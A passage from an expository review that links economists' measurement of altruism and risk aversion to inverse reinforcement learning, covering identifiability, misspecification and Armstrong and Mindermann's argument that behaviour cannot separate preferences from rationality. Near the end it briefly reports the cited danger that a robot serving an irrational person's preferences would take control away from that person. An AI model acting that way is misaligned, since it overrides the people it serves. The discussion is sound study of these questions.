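Saito's model predicts that people who care more about fair chances will tolerate more risk, because they put more weight on average payoffs and less on the spread of outcomes. Feldman and López Vargas found no such pattern among their participants. Cettolin and colleagues point out that, apart from its penalties for inequality, the model is linear in each person's payoff, so it has no curvature coefficient to describe ordinary risk aversion. Feldman and López Vargas's model has separate parameters for risk aversion and concern for fair chances, and it predicted held-out choices under risk better than an extended version of Saito's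 model with the same number of parameters.

### Risk as an excuse not to give

People may also treat risk differently when it gives them a reason to keep their money. To test this with comparable stakes, Exley first used a price list to find the donation to the American Red Cross, X, that each participant considered as good as 10 dollars for themselves. The average X was 17.30 dollars. She then compared two lotteries with the same probability P of paying out, one that paid the participant 10 dollars and one that paid the charity X.

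Under expected utility, the two lotteries are equally good whatever the person's α and curvature, because each offers the same chance of an equally good prize. Participants valued both lotteries at seven probabilities from 5% to 95%, once against sure amounts for themselves and once against sure amounts for the charity.

When the lottery and the sure amount went to the same recipient, participants treated risk to themselves and risk to the charity almost identically. At a given probability P, the two valuations, as percentages of the full prize, differed by no more than ten points in 83% of pairs. With power curves, this percentage is P^(1/(1 − r)), where r is the coefficient for whoever gets the money, so equal percentages imply equal curvature (r_s = r_o). This evidence excludes participants who never gave up their 10 dollars, because their choices on the list did not determine X.

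The similarity disappeared when participants had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity. A 5% risk that the charity would get nothing lowered the value they placed on its lottery by 32%, compared with 8% when their own money was not at stake. Averaged across probabilities, participants valued the charity's lotteries about 10 percentage points lower than before and their own about 5 points higher. Both changes made them more likely to keep the money.

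Distrust of the charity might explain why they valued its lotteries less, but not why they valued their own lotteries more. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, with 44 students, in which the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

Excuses of this kind can make r_s and r_o appear to differ when they do not. At a probability of 50%, participants valued a lottery at about 50% of its prize when they did not have to trade their own money against the charity's, which implies coefficients near zero for both payoffs. They valued the charity's lottery at 40% when the valuation was in dollars for themselves. Under the two-term model, this valuation depends only on r_s and implies a coefficient of 0.24. They valued their own lottery at 60% when the valuation was in dollars for the charity, which implies an r_o of −0.36, a liking for risk.

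The estimated altruism weight, α, also changes. For someone with an X of 16, the riskless choice implies an α of 0.38 if both utility curves are straight lines. If a 5% risk to the charity lowers the value of its lottery by 32%, this person values a 95% chance of $16 for the charity the same as $6.80 for themselves. An observer who applied the same straight-line assumption to that choice would estimate an α of 0.31.

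In *A Model of Justification*, Ridout (2020) explains the pattern by separating what people want from what they feel able to defend. A person has a true preference and a set of other preferences they consider justifiable. They rule out any option that no justifiable preference would rank first, then choose the remaining option they truly like best.

Suppose all justifiable preferences treat 16 dollars for the charity as equal to 10 for oneself, but differ in their aversion to risk. Someone who would rather keep their money cannot justify choosing a sure 10 dollars for themselves over a sure 20 for the charity. They can justify choosing a sure 8 dollars for themselves over a 95% chance of 16 for the charity, because some justifiable preferences are cautious enough to favor the 8 dollars. If the risk is to their own money instead, they can appeal to a justifiable preference that tolerates risk.

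In Ridout's account of the experiment, every justifiable preference values a dollar for the charity at least as much as a dollar for oneself. Taken literally, this conflicts with the responses to Exley's price list. Everyone would have to give up 10 dollars if the charity would get 12, yet 87% of the participants with a measurable X required more than 10 dollars for the charity, and half required at least 16. Putting a lower weight on the charity's money, as in the example above, removes the conflict.

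If the model is right, even a riskless gift may not reveal how much a person cares. Someone with an X of 16 might give only because they can't justify refusing, and their true α could be zero. An estimate of α from riskless gifts would then be too high, and one from choices that allow an excuse might be closer to the truth. Ridout shows that if the true and justifiable preferences all follow expected utility, and there is more than one justifiable preference, an observer can typically identify the true preference from the person's choices. The observer must see choices from enough different sets of options, and the person must treat each decision separately instead of trying to look consistent.

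### Misperceived amounts that look like altruism

People can also seem more or less altruistic than they are because they misjudge the amounts involved. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024), 300 participants repeatedly chose between a payment for themselves and a payment for another person. In half of the design, participants simply compared two amounts. For the treatment group, Witzig replaced each amount with a sum that participants had to work out.

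The harder task, which required arithmetic, made people respond less to changes in the payments. They also chose the other person's payment significantly more often, although the amounts were the same, so their choices made them look more altruistic.

To find out why, Witzig showed participants the same numbers again and asked only which was larger. The treatment group was again less sensitive to the numbers, and less likely to pick the one that had been their own payment. Concern for others could not have caused this, since nobody else would gain from their answers. Witzig suggests that people who are unsure of an amount rely on their expectations, and that participants here expected the other person's payment to be larger.

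In Witzig's model, utility is linear, and a person takes their own payment if

ln(own payment/other's payment) > ln(α/(1 − α))

The person perceives both sides with some error and combines what they perceive with what they expect. Suppose someone has an α of 0.33 and perceives their own preference correctly, but estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the payments by giving their expectation a quarter of the weight. If they expect their own payment to be a quarter of the other's, they will typically switch when their own payment is 63% of the other's, and will appear to have an α of 0.39. If they expect equal payments, they will appear to have an α of 0.28. The direction of the error depends on the expectation, so a researcher can't correct it by assuming that confusion always makes people look generous.

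Misperception can also distort the curvature coefficients. Witzig cites research in which imprecise perception of payoffs and probabilities produces apparent aversion to risk, so some of the curvature in a lottery task may not come from utility. In a dictator game, someone who barely notices a change in the price of giving will respond to it weakly, and fitting the CES model to those choices will produce a high coefficient. If misperception is stronger in one task than the other, fitting both with a single coefficient will distort the estimate of α.

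The number-comparison task can measure the problem because it uses the same figures and has a correct answer. Witzig's model of noisy perception also explained the altruistic choices better than a standard model in which people know their utilities and choose with random error. A researcher who adds such a task to an experiment on giving can estimate people's expectations about the numbers separately from their concern for the recipient.

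## Inferring a reward function from an agent that dislikes risk

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Computer scientists use it when they can't write down a goal for a machine but can show it examples of good behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route, such as speed, safety or scenery. The project improved the quality of route recommendations by 16% to 24%.

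The agent moves through a series of states, such as junctions on a road. In each state it takes an action, and that action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state. A reward function gives each step a number, the reward, for how good it is for the agent, and a discount factor below 1 reduces the value of later rewards. A policy gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy.

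The choice between a gamble and 7 dollars with 1 for a stranger is a problem of this kind with a single decision. The learner has to infer the agent's reward function, which includes the weight the agent gives to the stranger's dollar.

### Many rewards, one policy

Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, recognised that it has no unique solution. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with anything the agent does. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policies unchanged, but this is harmless because the two reward functions have the same best policies in every other environment too.

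In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which reward functions lead to the same policy under three standard models of behaviour. In the first, the agent always takes an optimal action. In the second, the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally, and β is how reliably the agent picks the better action. In the third, maximal causal entropy, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random.

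Randomness in the agent's choices helps the learner, because how often the agent makes a mistake shows how much it loses by making it. Under either of the random models, observing the agent's full policy reveals how it ranks all possible policies in that environment. If the agent never makes mistakes, its behaviour usually reveals only which policies are best.

These results don't carry over to new environments. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent or a stranger wins a prize, and the agent prefers the flip to an alternative with a reward of 4. This choice fits both a selfish reward function, which gives 10 if the agent wins and 0 if the stranger does, and a selfless one, which gives 0 if the agent wins and 10 if the stranger does, because the flip has an expected reward of 5 under both. But if the agent's chance of winning rises to 90%, the expected reward is 9 for a selfish agent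 and 1 for a selfless one, who would now prefer the alternative.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the odds change even slightly, the reward functions that fit the original behaviour include some that differ as much as possible in the new environment.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk, then disabled two of its legs. One imitation method, whose learned reward depended on how the ant had originally moved, failed completely. The ant learned to crawl with a method designed to separate the reward from the workings of the environment. That separation is guaranteed only if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the reward depends on the state alone.

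### When the learner assumes risk neutrality

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it maximises expected total reward. Suppose a learner makes this assumption and models the reward as the agent's own dollars plus *a* times the stranger's dollars. If the agent prefers $7 for itself and $1 for the stranger to the gamble, the learner infers that *a* is at least 2. It then predicts that the agent will also prefer the $7 and $1 to a sure $8.50 for itself.

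The selfish agent takes the 8.50. The learner infers that a is at most 1.5, which contradicts its earlier conclusion. The additional environment shows that the learner made an error, but not which assumption was wrong.

A more flexible learner could avoid the contradiction by giving each outcome its own reward. Rewards of 2.65 for the outcome with the 7 and the 1, 2.92 for the 8.50, 4.24 for the 18 and 0 for nothing fit both choices. These are the square roots of the agent's own dollars, so the learner would have put the curvature into the reward function.

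This solution works for a single decision but can fail when payoffs accumulate over several. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe a person choosing between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the sure 50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they have already earned 1,000.

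Square-root utility over total earnings produces this pattern if the gamble has an even chance of paying out. With no earlier earnings, the sure 50 euros has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 6.12. With 1,000 euros already earned, the sure option has a utility of 32.40 and the gamble has an expected utility of 32.77. If the state doesn't record earlier earnings, a reward that depends only on the state and the action can explain both choices only if it gives the two options exactly the same value.

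*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that Markovian reward functions can't express most tasks in which the agent cares about risk. A learner that assumes the agent is risk-neutral may therefore have no correct reward function to find, however much of the agent's behavior it observes.

### Learning the attitude to risk

Lazzati and Metelli let the learner infer the agent's attitude to risk separately from its reward. Over H steps with rewards R₁ to R_H, they assume that the agent maximises

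E[φ(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H)]

Here φ is a continuous function that always rises with the total reward. As in the previous section, a straight φ means risk neutrality and a φ that flattens means risk aversion. Because φ applies to the total, the agent's best action can depend on the reward it has already earned.

The selfish agent with square-root utility shows this too. If it had 4 dollars from an earlier step, it would switch to the gamble, because the sure 7 would be worth √11, or 3.32, and the gamble would be worth half of √22 plus half of √4, or 3.35. A risk-neutral altruist with a relative weight above 2 would take the 7 and the 1 however much it already had.

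Behaviour in one environment only loosely constrains φ. If the learner knows that the agent is selfish and sets φ(0) to 0, the choice of 7 dollars shows only that φ(7) is at least half of φ(18). Lazzati and Metelli prove that two versions of φ can both fit everything the agent does in one environment, yet share no best policy once the odds or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost perfect under one version can be much worse under another.

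Each new environment can rule out some versions of φ. Suppose the learner varies the chance that the gamble pays 18 dollars. The selfish agent takes the 7 dollars when the chance is 62% and gambles when it is 63%, so φ(7) must lie between 62% and 63% of φ(18). For problems with at least three states, two actions and two steps, Lazzati and Metelli prove that φ becomes unique if the learner sees all the agent's best fixed policies under every possible combination of odds and rewards, though no real observer will have that much data.

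They also provide two algorithms. CATY-UL tests a proposed φ. It estimates how much expected utility the agent would give up in each environment if that φ were correct, and accepts the φ if the sum is small enough. TRACTOR-UL searches for a φ that fits. It guesses a φ, computes the best policy under it, and compares the total rewards this policy earns with those the agent earned. It lowers φ at totals that the computed policy reaches more often than the agent does, raises it at totals that the agent reaches more often, and repeats. Both algorithms have guarantees if the learner has enough data, but the amount required grows quickly. When CATY-UL tests many candidates, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of demonstrations in the guarantee by about 16.

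### A five-step game with 15 players

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with four levels and five steps. At each step, a player could collect a payment and stay at the same level, or collect twice as much with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level. The player could also forgo payment for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The basic payment rose with each level, from nothing at the bottom to 30, 100 and then 500 euros. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, a dependence that standard models of inverse reinforcement learning don't allow.

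Lazzati and Metelli then calculated the share of the best possible expected utility that each player would give up under different versions of φ. The average was 28% when φ was a straight line, 13% when it was a square root, and 45% when it was a square, which represents a liking for risk.

They took the lower figure for the square root as evidence against risk neutrality, but the measure itself produces lower figures for functions that flatten. Someone who gets a sure 72 euros when a sure 100 was available loses 28% under a straight line and 15% under a square root, although no risk is involved. Much of the gap between their figures of 28% and 13% may therefore come from the measure.

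A fourth version of φ came from each player's answers to eight questions about lotteries. In each, the player stated what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as a sure sum of between 10 and 2,000 euros. The average loss under these personal curves was 22%. Lazzati and Metelli say the square root did better for every player, but in their figures it did so for only 12 of the 15. They suggest that people can't consistently apply their attitude to a single lottery over five steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. If people treat single lotteries and longer problems differently, a correction based on lotteries may fail for an agent that makes a series of decisions.

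Two of the players behaved almost perfectly under all four versions, so their answers say almost nothing about their attitude to risk.

### The weight on others has to come first

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner already knows the reward. They describe learning the reward and φ together as more interesting and more difficult, and leave it for future work. They mention earlier methods that infer both, but these use simpler environments or assume that the agent ignores what it has earned so far.

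To know the reward of an agent that may care about a stranger, a learner must know how much weight the agent puts on the stranger's payoff. If the reward is the agent's dollars plus *a* times the stranger's, the original choice shows only that φ(7 + *a*) is at least half of φ(18). A learner that assumes *a* = 0 concludes that the agent dislikes risk, while one that assumes *a* = 2 finds no sign of this. Neither can tell from this choice whether its assumed weight is wrong.

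A learner can infer the weight a from choices without risk. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every action has a certain outcome, φ has no effect on which policies are best. An agent that takes a sure 8.50 dollars over 7 for itself and 1 for the stranger must therefore have an a of at most 1.5, whatever its φ. If it also takes 8 dollars over that same split, its a is at most 1. Once riskless choices have determined the reward, the learner can use choices between gambles to find φ.

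This order also suits Eva, the hypothetical dictator who gambles more cautiously than her gifts suggest. The learner can infer W, the value she places on each division of money, from her gifts, use it as the reward, and then infer φ from her gambles. If the reward were linear in both payoffs, the learner would attribute all of her curvature to φ and misjudge her gifts.

When payments arrive over several steps, the learner must also decide whether the agent's utility is curved in each payment or in the total. Lazzati and Metelli apply φ to the total, but they cite work by Cao, Wu and Xu that applies a utility function to the reward at each step.

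### How much misspecification can a learner tolerate?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the learner has a false model of the agent's behaviour. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. A model is robust to a given mistake if every reward function the learner might infer is close to the true one.

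A learner that uses the Boltzmann model still recovers the right ranking of policies if it assumes the wrong value of β, the agent's reliability. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only mistake that never affects the ranking. If the learner only needs to find the best policies, it can use the Boltzmann model for any agent that sometimes takes each action and is most likely to choose the one with the highest expected reward. A selfish, risk-averse agent doesn't meet this condition, because it prefers 7 dollars to a gamble that pays 9 on average.

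Mistakes about the discount factor or the odds are more serious. Skalse and Abate show that even the smallest error in either makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large.

A small error in the discount factor can matter a lot. Suppose a reward function includes 90 points for entering a state and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel out and don't affect its behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.91, they add up to a loss of 1 point. If the amounts were 90,000 and 100,000, the loss would be 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function. The agent's behaviour puts no limit on the size of amounts that cancel out.

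Errors in real estimates of discounting can be much larger than this. The Danish estimates of discount rates fell by more than half when the researchers allowed for curved utility. A learner that ignores curvature may therefore get both the discount factor and the attitude to risk wrong.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause serious errors in the inferred reward function. Suppose a Boltzmann agent with a β of 1 chooses whether a stranger gets a dollar, at no cost to itself. If it values the stranger's dollar at 0.01, it gives the dollar 50.25% of the time. If it values the dollar at −0.01, because it slightly prefers the stranger to have less, it gives the dollar 49.75% of the time. A frequency estimated from a thousand choices has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the learner could easily infer that an agent with ill will towards the stranger is kind.

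Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. They add that the proof concerns nearly indifferent agents, which may be rare. But a selfish person choosing for a stranger is nearly indifferent, so the weakness matters for measuring altruism.

These are worst-case results, and most of them allow almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner could do better by considering a smaller set of reward functions, provided it includes the true one. Gauriot and colleagues did this in their simulations by using a utility function with only a few unknown parameters. Wrongly assuming equal curvature then caused a small error in α when the two coefficients were nearly equal, but still a large one when they were far apart.

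### Acting when the reward is only partly known

A learner may have to act before it can identify the reward. Most methods then pick one of the reward functions that fit the data and treat it as correct. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit.

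Suppose a trustee must choose between keeping 10 dollars for a person and giving 12 to a stranger. The trustee knows that the person's utility is linear and that the weight they put on the stranger's money, relative to their own, is between 0 and 1. If the trustee keeps the 10 dollars, the person can lose at most the equivalent of 2 dollars, which happens if the weight is 1. If the trustee gives the stranger 12 dollars, the person can lose up to 10, which happens if the weight is 0. The robust choice is therefore to keep the 10 dollars. A trustee who arbitrarily picked a weight of 0.9 would give the 12 dollars to the stranger.

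Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of the best choice the "uninformativeness" of the data for that purpose. Here it is 2 dollars. If a price list had shown that the weight was between one half and two thirds, the uninformativeness would be zero, because keeping the 10 dollars would be right for every weight in that range. The same data would still be uninformative if the trustee had to state what 12 dollars for the stranger are worth to the person. The answer could be anything from 6 to 8 dollars, so the best estimate, 7, could be off by as much as 1 dollar.

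They also developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that applies this approach to the problem of judging how much better one policy is than another.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those the learner considers. If the trustee had wrongly assumed risk neutrality and concluded that the weight was at least 2, giving the 12 dollars away would seem to carry no risk of loss, but it would cost a selfish person the full 10 dollars.

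### When beliefs are unknown too

Economists developed a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, in the 1980s. They use it to infer preferences from decisions over time and to predict how people will respond to new policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish drivers' preferences under a high tax on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax.

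Economists usually attribute randomness in an agent's choices to influences the observer can't see, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that the agent randomises. Rawat and Rust show that the standard models in both fields nevertheless give the same formula for the probability of each action.

In both fields, observed choices also contain too little information to determine the rewards. Even if the observer knows the discount factor and the agent's beliefs, an environment with 10 states and 3 actions has 30 rewards to find and only 20 independent choice probabilities to find them from. An observer could set the reward of each action in each state to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. These rewards would fit the behaviour perfectly but could still give wrong predictions in a new environment.

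Economists often fill the gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that readers get zero reward when they stop reading. If such an assumption is wrong, the model will fit just as well, but its estimates of the other rewards will be wrong. Some predictions don't need the assumption. For example, an observer who can't tell Ann from Bob after seeing each keep 8 dollars and give 2 can still predict that either would keep 80 of 100 dollars at the same price.

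Observing the agent in a second environment can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that the rewards can be identified up to a constant from the agent's behavior in two environments with sufficiently different odds.

Such results usually require the observer to know what the agent believes about the odds. The common assumption is rational expectations, meaning the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods learning directly from observed behaviour, without a model of the odds, still make this assumption implicitly.

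False beliefs provide a third explanation for the original choice. A selfish, risk-neutral agent that thought the gamble had only a 25% chance of paying 18 dollars would value it at 4.50 dollars and take the 7. A selfish agent with square-root utility that knew the true chance was 50% would value it at 4.50 dollars too. Changing the prize wouldn't distinguish the two agents, because both would still value the gamble at a quarter of the prize.

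Beliefs are easier to infer when the observer knows the reward. Anderson and colleagues, whom Rawat and Rust cite, assumed that professional tennis players serve only to win the game, and so could infer what the players believed about how each serve affected their chances. An observer measuring altruism can't assume the reward in this way, because the reward is what they are trying to infer.

In this example, a gamble that always pays something can distinguish false beliefs from a curved utility function. For an even chance of 25 dollars or 1 dollar, the agent with square-root utility would accept as little as 9 dollars for sure, as Ann would. The risk-neutral agent that believes the higher prize has only a 25% chance would accept as little as 7 dollars.

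## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from rationality

Every method described so far assumes something about how agents turn their preferences into actions. Economists usually assume that people maximise expected utility apart from random errors, and in the Boltzmann model, agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much an observer can infer without any such assumption.

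They describe a person with two unknowns. One is a reward function, R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The other is a planner, p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy. The observer can therefore predict what the person will do in every state, and would learn nothing by watching for longer. The observer must still divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

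### Every reward function fits every policy

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, only planners that would never produce the observed policy, whatever the reward.

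Ann, who keeps 8 of her 10 dollars and gives 2, has an α of 0.33 if she chooses what she likes best. Suppose instead that she cares only about her own money, but habitually treats strangers as neighbours who will return a favour. Her α is then 0, but with a habit of the right strength she would give exactly what she would give with an α of 0.33, whatever the price and budget. Changing the price of giving therefore can't show which account of Ann is correct, although it does distinguish her from Bob.

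A helper who doesn't know someone's reward function can't guarantee to lose less than half of the worst possible loss across all reward functions, according to a proof by Everitt and colleagues that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Anything a policy gains under a reward function R it loses under −R, so its regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the two regrets must then be half the gap or more. The result follows from taking R to be the reward function with the largest gap, because that gap is the worst possible loss.

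For example, suppose a trustee must choose one of two options for someone, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to that person. Whichever option the trustee picks could be worth 2 less than the other. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case loss to 1 on average. No method guarantees a smaller average loss, even if the trustee knows everything the person would ever do.

### A generous agent and its mirror image

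Suppose Gita is risk neutral and values a stranger's dollar as much as 2.50 dollars of her own. Given a choice between 8 dollars for herself and 7 dollars for herself plus 1 for a stranger, she takes the second option, because it is worth 9.5 to her. Now suppose a second agent has the opposite reward function, so it wants itself and the stranger to have as little as possible, but it always picks the option with the lowest expected reward. The options are worth −8 and −9.5 to it, so it also takes the second. The two agents make the same choice in every case, with or without risk.

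Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as one that treats each reward function as the original planner would treat that function's negative. For any planner, however biased, replacing both the planner and the reward function with their negatives leaves behaviour unchanged.

A helper would hand out money if it maximised Gita's reward, but destroy money if it maximised her mirror image's. The relative weight doesn't distinguish the two rewards, since −2.5 divided by −1 is also 2.5. The two-term utility function for dictator games excludes the mirror image only because it is based on the assumption that people like money and try to get what they like. Few would object to this assumption, but it doesn't come from the data.

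### Why simpler explanations are not enough

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here, because some very simple accounts of a person are useless. Applied to Ann, three of these are:

- Ann wants nothing. Her reward is zero for every action, and her planner outputs her actual gifts whatever the reward.
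- Ann wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- Ann wants to do anything else. Her reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such accounts degenerate and prove that all three fit any policy. None of these accounts includes the recipient, so they give no value for α.

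Armstrong and Mindermann compare accounts by complexity, which they measure as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Given the shortest program for any account that fits Ann's behaviour, running its planner on its reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the degenerate accounts. Each degenerate account is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest account that fits. A few lines also turn any account into its negative.

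The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for Ann's true planner and reward function, and every other account needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann first state what they call semi-formal versions of their claims for a "reasonable" language, then prove precise versions for any language in which the conversions above lengthen a program by at most a constant, c. How small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgement.

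The claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported only by qualitative arguments. A sensible account would have to record, for instance, how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also reflect contestable judgements about which behaviour is irrational. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

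These arguments suggest that a sensible account is complex, but a full description of someone's behaviour is complex too. The shortest way to generate the behaviour might be to simulate the person's real goals and biases, in which case the sensible account would be about as simple as any. The result about negatives doesn't depend on the conjecture, so even if the sensible account is the simplest of all, an account with the opposite reward function is nearly as simple.

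A small difference in complexity could still make one account much more probable than another. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves an account's probability for each extra binary digit in its program. If the program for Gita's mirror image is ten digits longer than the program for Gita, the mirror image starts out about a thousand times less likely. But these odds depend on the choice of programming language, and nothing Gita does can change them. A language designed for engineers who minimise costs might give the mirror image the shorter program.

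Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time. The account in which Ann wants nothing still does well, because it takes about as long to run as her policy does. The other two accounts also do well if the planner has access to the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that mixtures of them would meet that requirement.

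### Caution as a preference or as a mistake

Other ambiguities are more realistic than mirror images and people who want nothing, which are easy to dismiss. For example, all four people in the table choose 7 dollars for themselves and 1 for a stranger over a 50% chance of 18 dollars, but the gamble would have been better for two of them.

| | What the person wants | How the person chooses | Better option for the person |
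|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | The square root of his own dollars | Maximises the expected amount of what he wants | 7 and 1 |
| Gita | Her own dollars plus 2.5 times the stranger's | Maximises the expected amount of what she wants | 7 and 1 |
| Hugo | His own dollars | Treats a 50% chance as 35% | Gamble |
| Iris | Her own dollars | Maximises the expected square root of her dollars, out of needless timidity | Gamble |

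Someone who cares only about their own money will take a certain 7 dollars over a 50% chance of 18 dollars if they treat that chance as anything below 7/18, or about 39%. Hugo values the gamble at 6.30 dollars, but it pays 9 dollars on average, so someone acting for him should take the gamble.

Further choices can separate some of these people. Only Gita would turn down 8 dollars for herself to get 7 for herself and 1 for the stranger. If the sure option were 5 dollars with nothing for the stranger, Finn would take it, because the gamble is worth only 4.50 to him, while Hugo would gamble. But Finn and Iris make the same choice in every situation, even though someone acting for them should take the sure 7 dollars for Finn and gamble for Iris. Gambling would give Finn something he values at 4.50 dollars instead of 7, and taking the 7 would cost Iris 2 dollars on average.

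The same difficulty arises with Eva, who gambles more cautiously than her gifts to others suggest. From her choices we can infer both W, the value she places on each division of money, and φ, her attitude to risk, but not whether someone acting for her should adopt that attitude or maximise the expected value of W.

Some would deny that Iris makes any mistake. On a strict reading of expected utility theory, the scale of utility has no meaning beyond choices between gambles, so Iris has square-root utility, like Finn. Calling her timid assumes that dollars measure how good an outcome is for her, whatever gambles she chooses. Her choices can't confirm this claim about her welfare.

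A trustee who doesn't know whether a person is like Finn or like Iris could pick the option with the smaller worst-case loss. At worst, taking the sure 7 dollars costs the person 2 dollars and gambling costs 2.50, so the trustee takes the 7 dollars. If the prize rises to 20 dollars, the worst-case losses become 3 dollars for the sure 7 and 2 dollars for the gamble, so the trustee gambles, even though Finn and Iris would both refuse to. Armstrong and Mindermann point out the general danger that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

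The framework also applies to manipulation. Suppose a donor gives 2 dollars unprompted but 8 dollars after a high-pressure appeal. The donor may be rational in both cases and value giving more after the appeal, or the donor's wishes may have stayed the same and the pressure overrode them. Both accounts fit the same policy, but they imply different values of α for someone under pressure.

### Which ambiguities more choices can remove

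In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's reward. Representational ambiguity arises because some reward functions, such as a function and the same function multiplied by two, can't be told apart in any environment. Experimental ambiguity arises because the environments observed so far don't provide enough information, and observing the agent in new ones can remove it.

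Amin and Singh prove this for an agent that always acts optimally, using a method similar to measuring curvature with lotteries. The learner first offers choices between outcomes to find the best and the worst. For each other outcome, it then offers a choice between that outcome for sure and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each choice halves the range of odds that could make the agent indifferent, and a single environment can test many outcomes at once.

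Finn's worst outcome might be $0 and his best $18. He considers $7 as good as a 62.4% chance of $18 and otherwise $0. The learner could find this percentage to within a tenth of a percentage point in ten rounds, each halving the range of possible values. On a scale where $0 has value 0 and $18 has value 1, the learner correctly concludes that $7 has value 0.624 to him.

Amin and Singh also tested a learner that had less control over the environment and could only add or remove walls in a simulated maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried could misjudge a square's value by more than 5 points. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to identify the rewards.

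Armstrong and Mindermann add an ambiguity about the planner, which arises when the agent may not be acting optimally. If Amin and Singh's learner queried Iris, it would again estimate that 7 dollars are worth 62.4% as much as 18, although to her they are worth only 39% as much. More questions would not reveal the error, because Iris always gives the same answers as Finn.

Uncertainty about curvature therefore comes largely from the limits of the experiment. An observer who assumes that people maximise the two-term utility function can recover α and both coefficients from enough choices at varied prices and budgets. No set of choices can identify the planner in this way. In both problems, though, knowing one unknown helps to find the other. An observer who already knows either the planner or the reward function can learn about the other from behaviour, but that prior knowledge must come from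 a source other than the behaviour being explained.

### Agreement about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't supply. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. A machine could perhaps start from the same ones.

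One of several candidates in Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* is to trust expressions of regret, especially when people regret their decision and not just how it turned out. If Iris says before the coin lands that she knows she should have gambled, and Finn says he is happy with his choice, their statements distinguish them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, however, such statements are behaviour too, and the observer has to assume that they are accurate, although people sometimes lie or misjudge themselves. A database of known lies wouldn't solve this, because it would consist of other people's judgements about who was lying.

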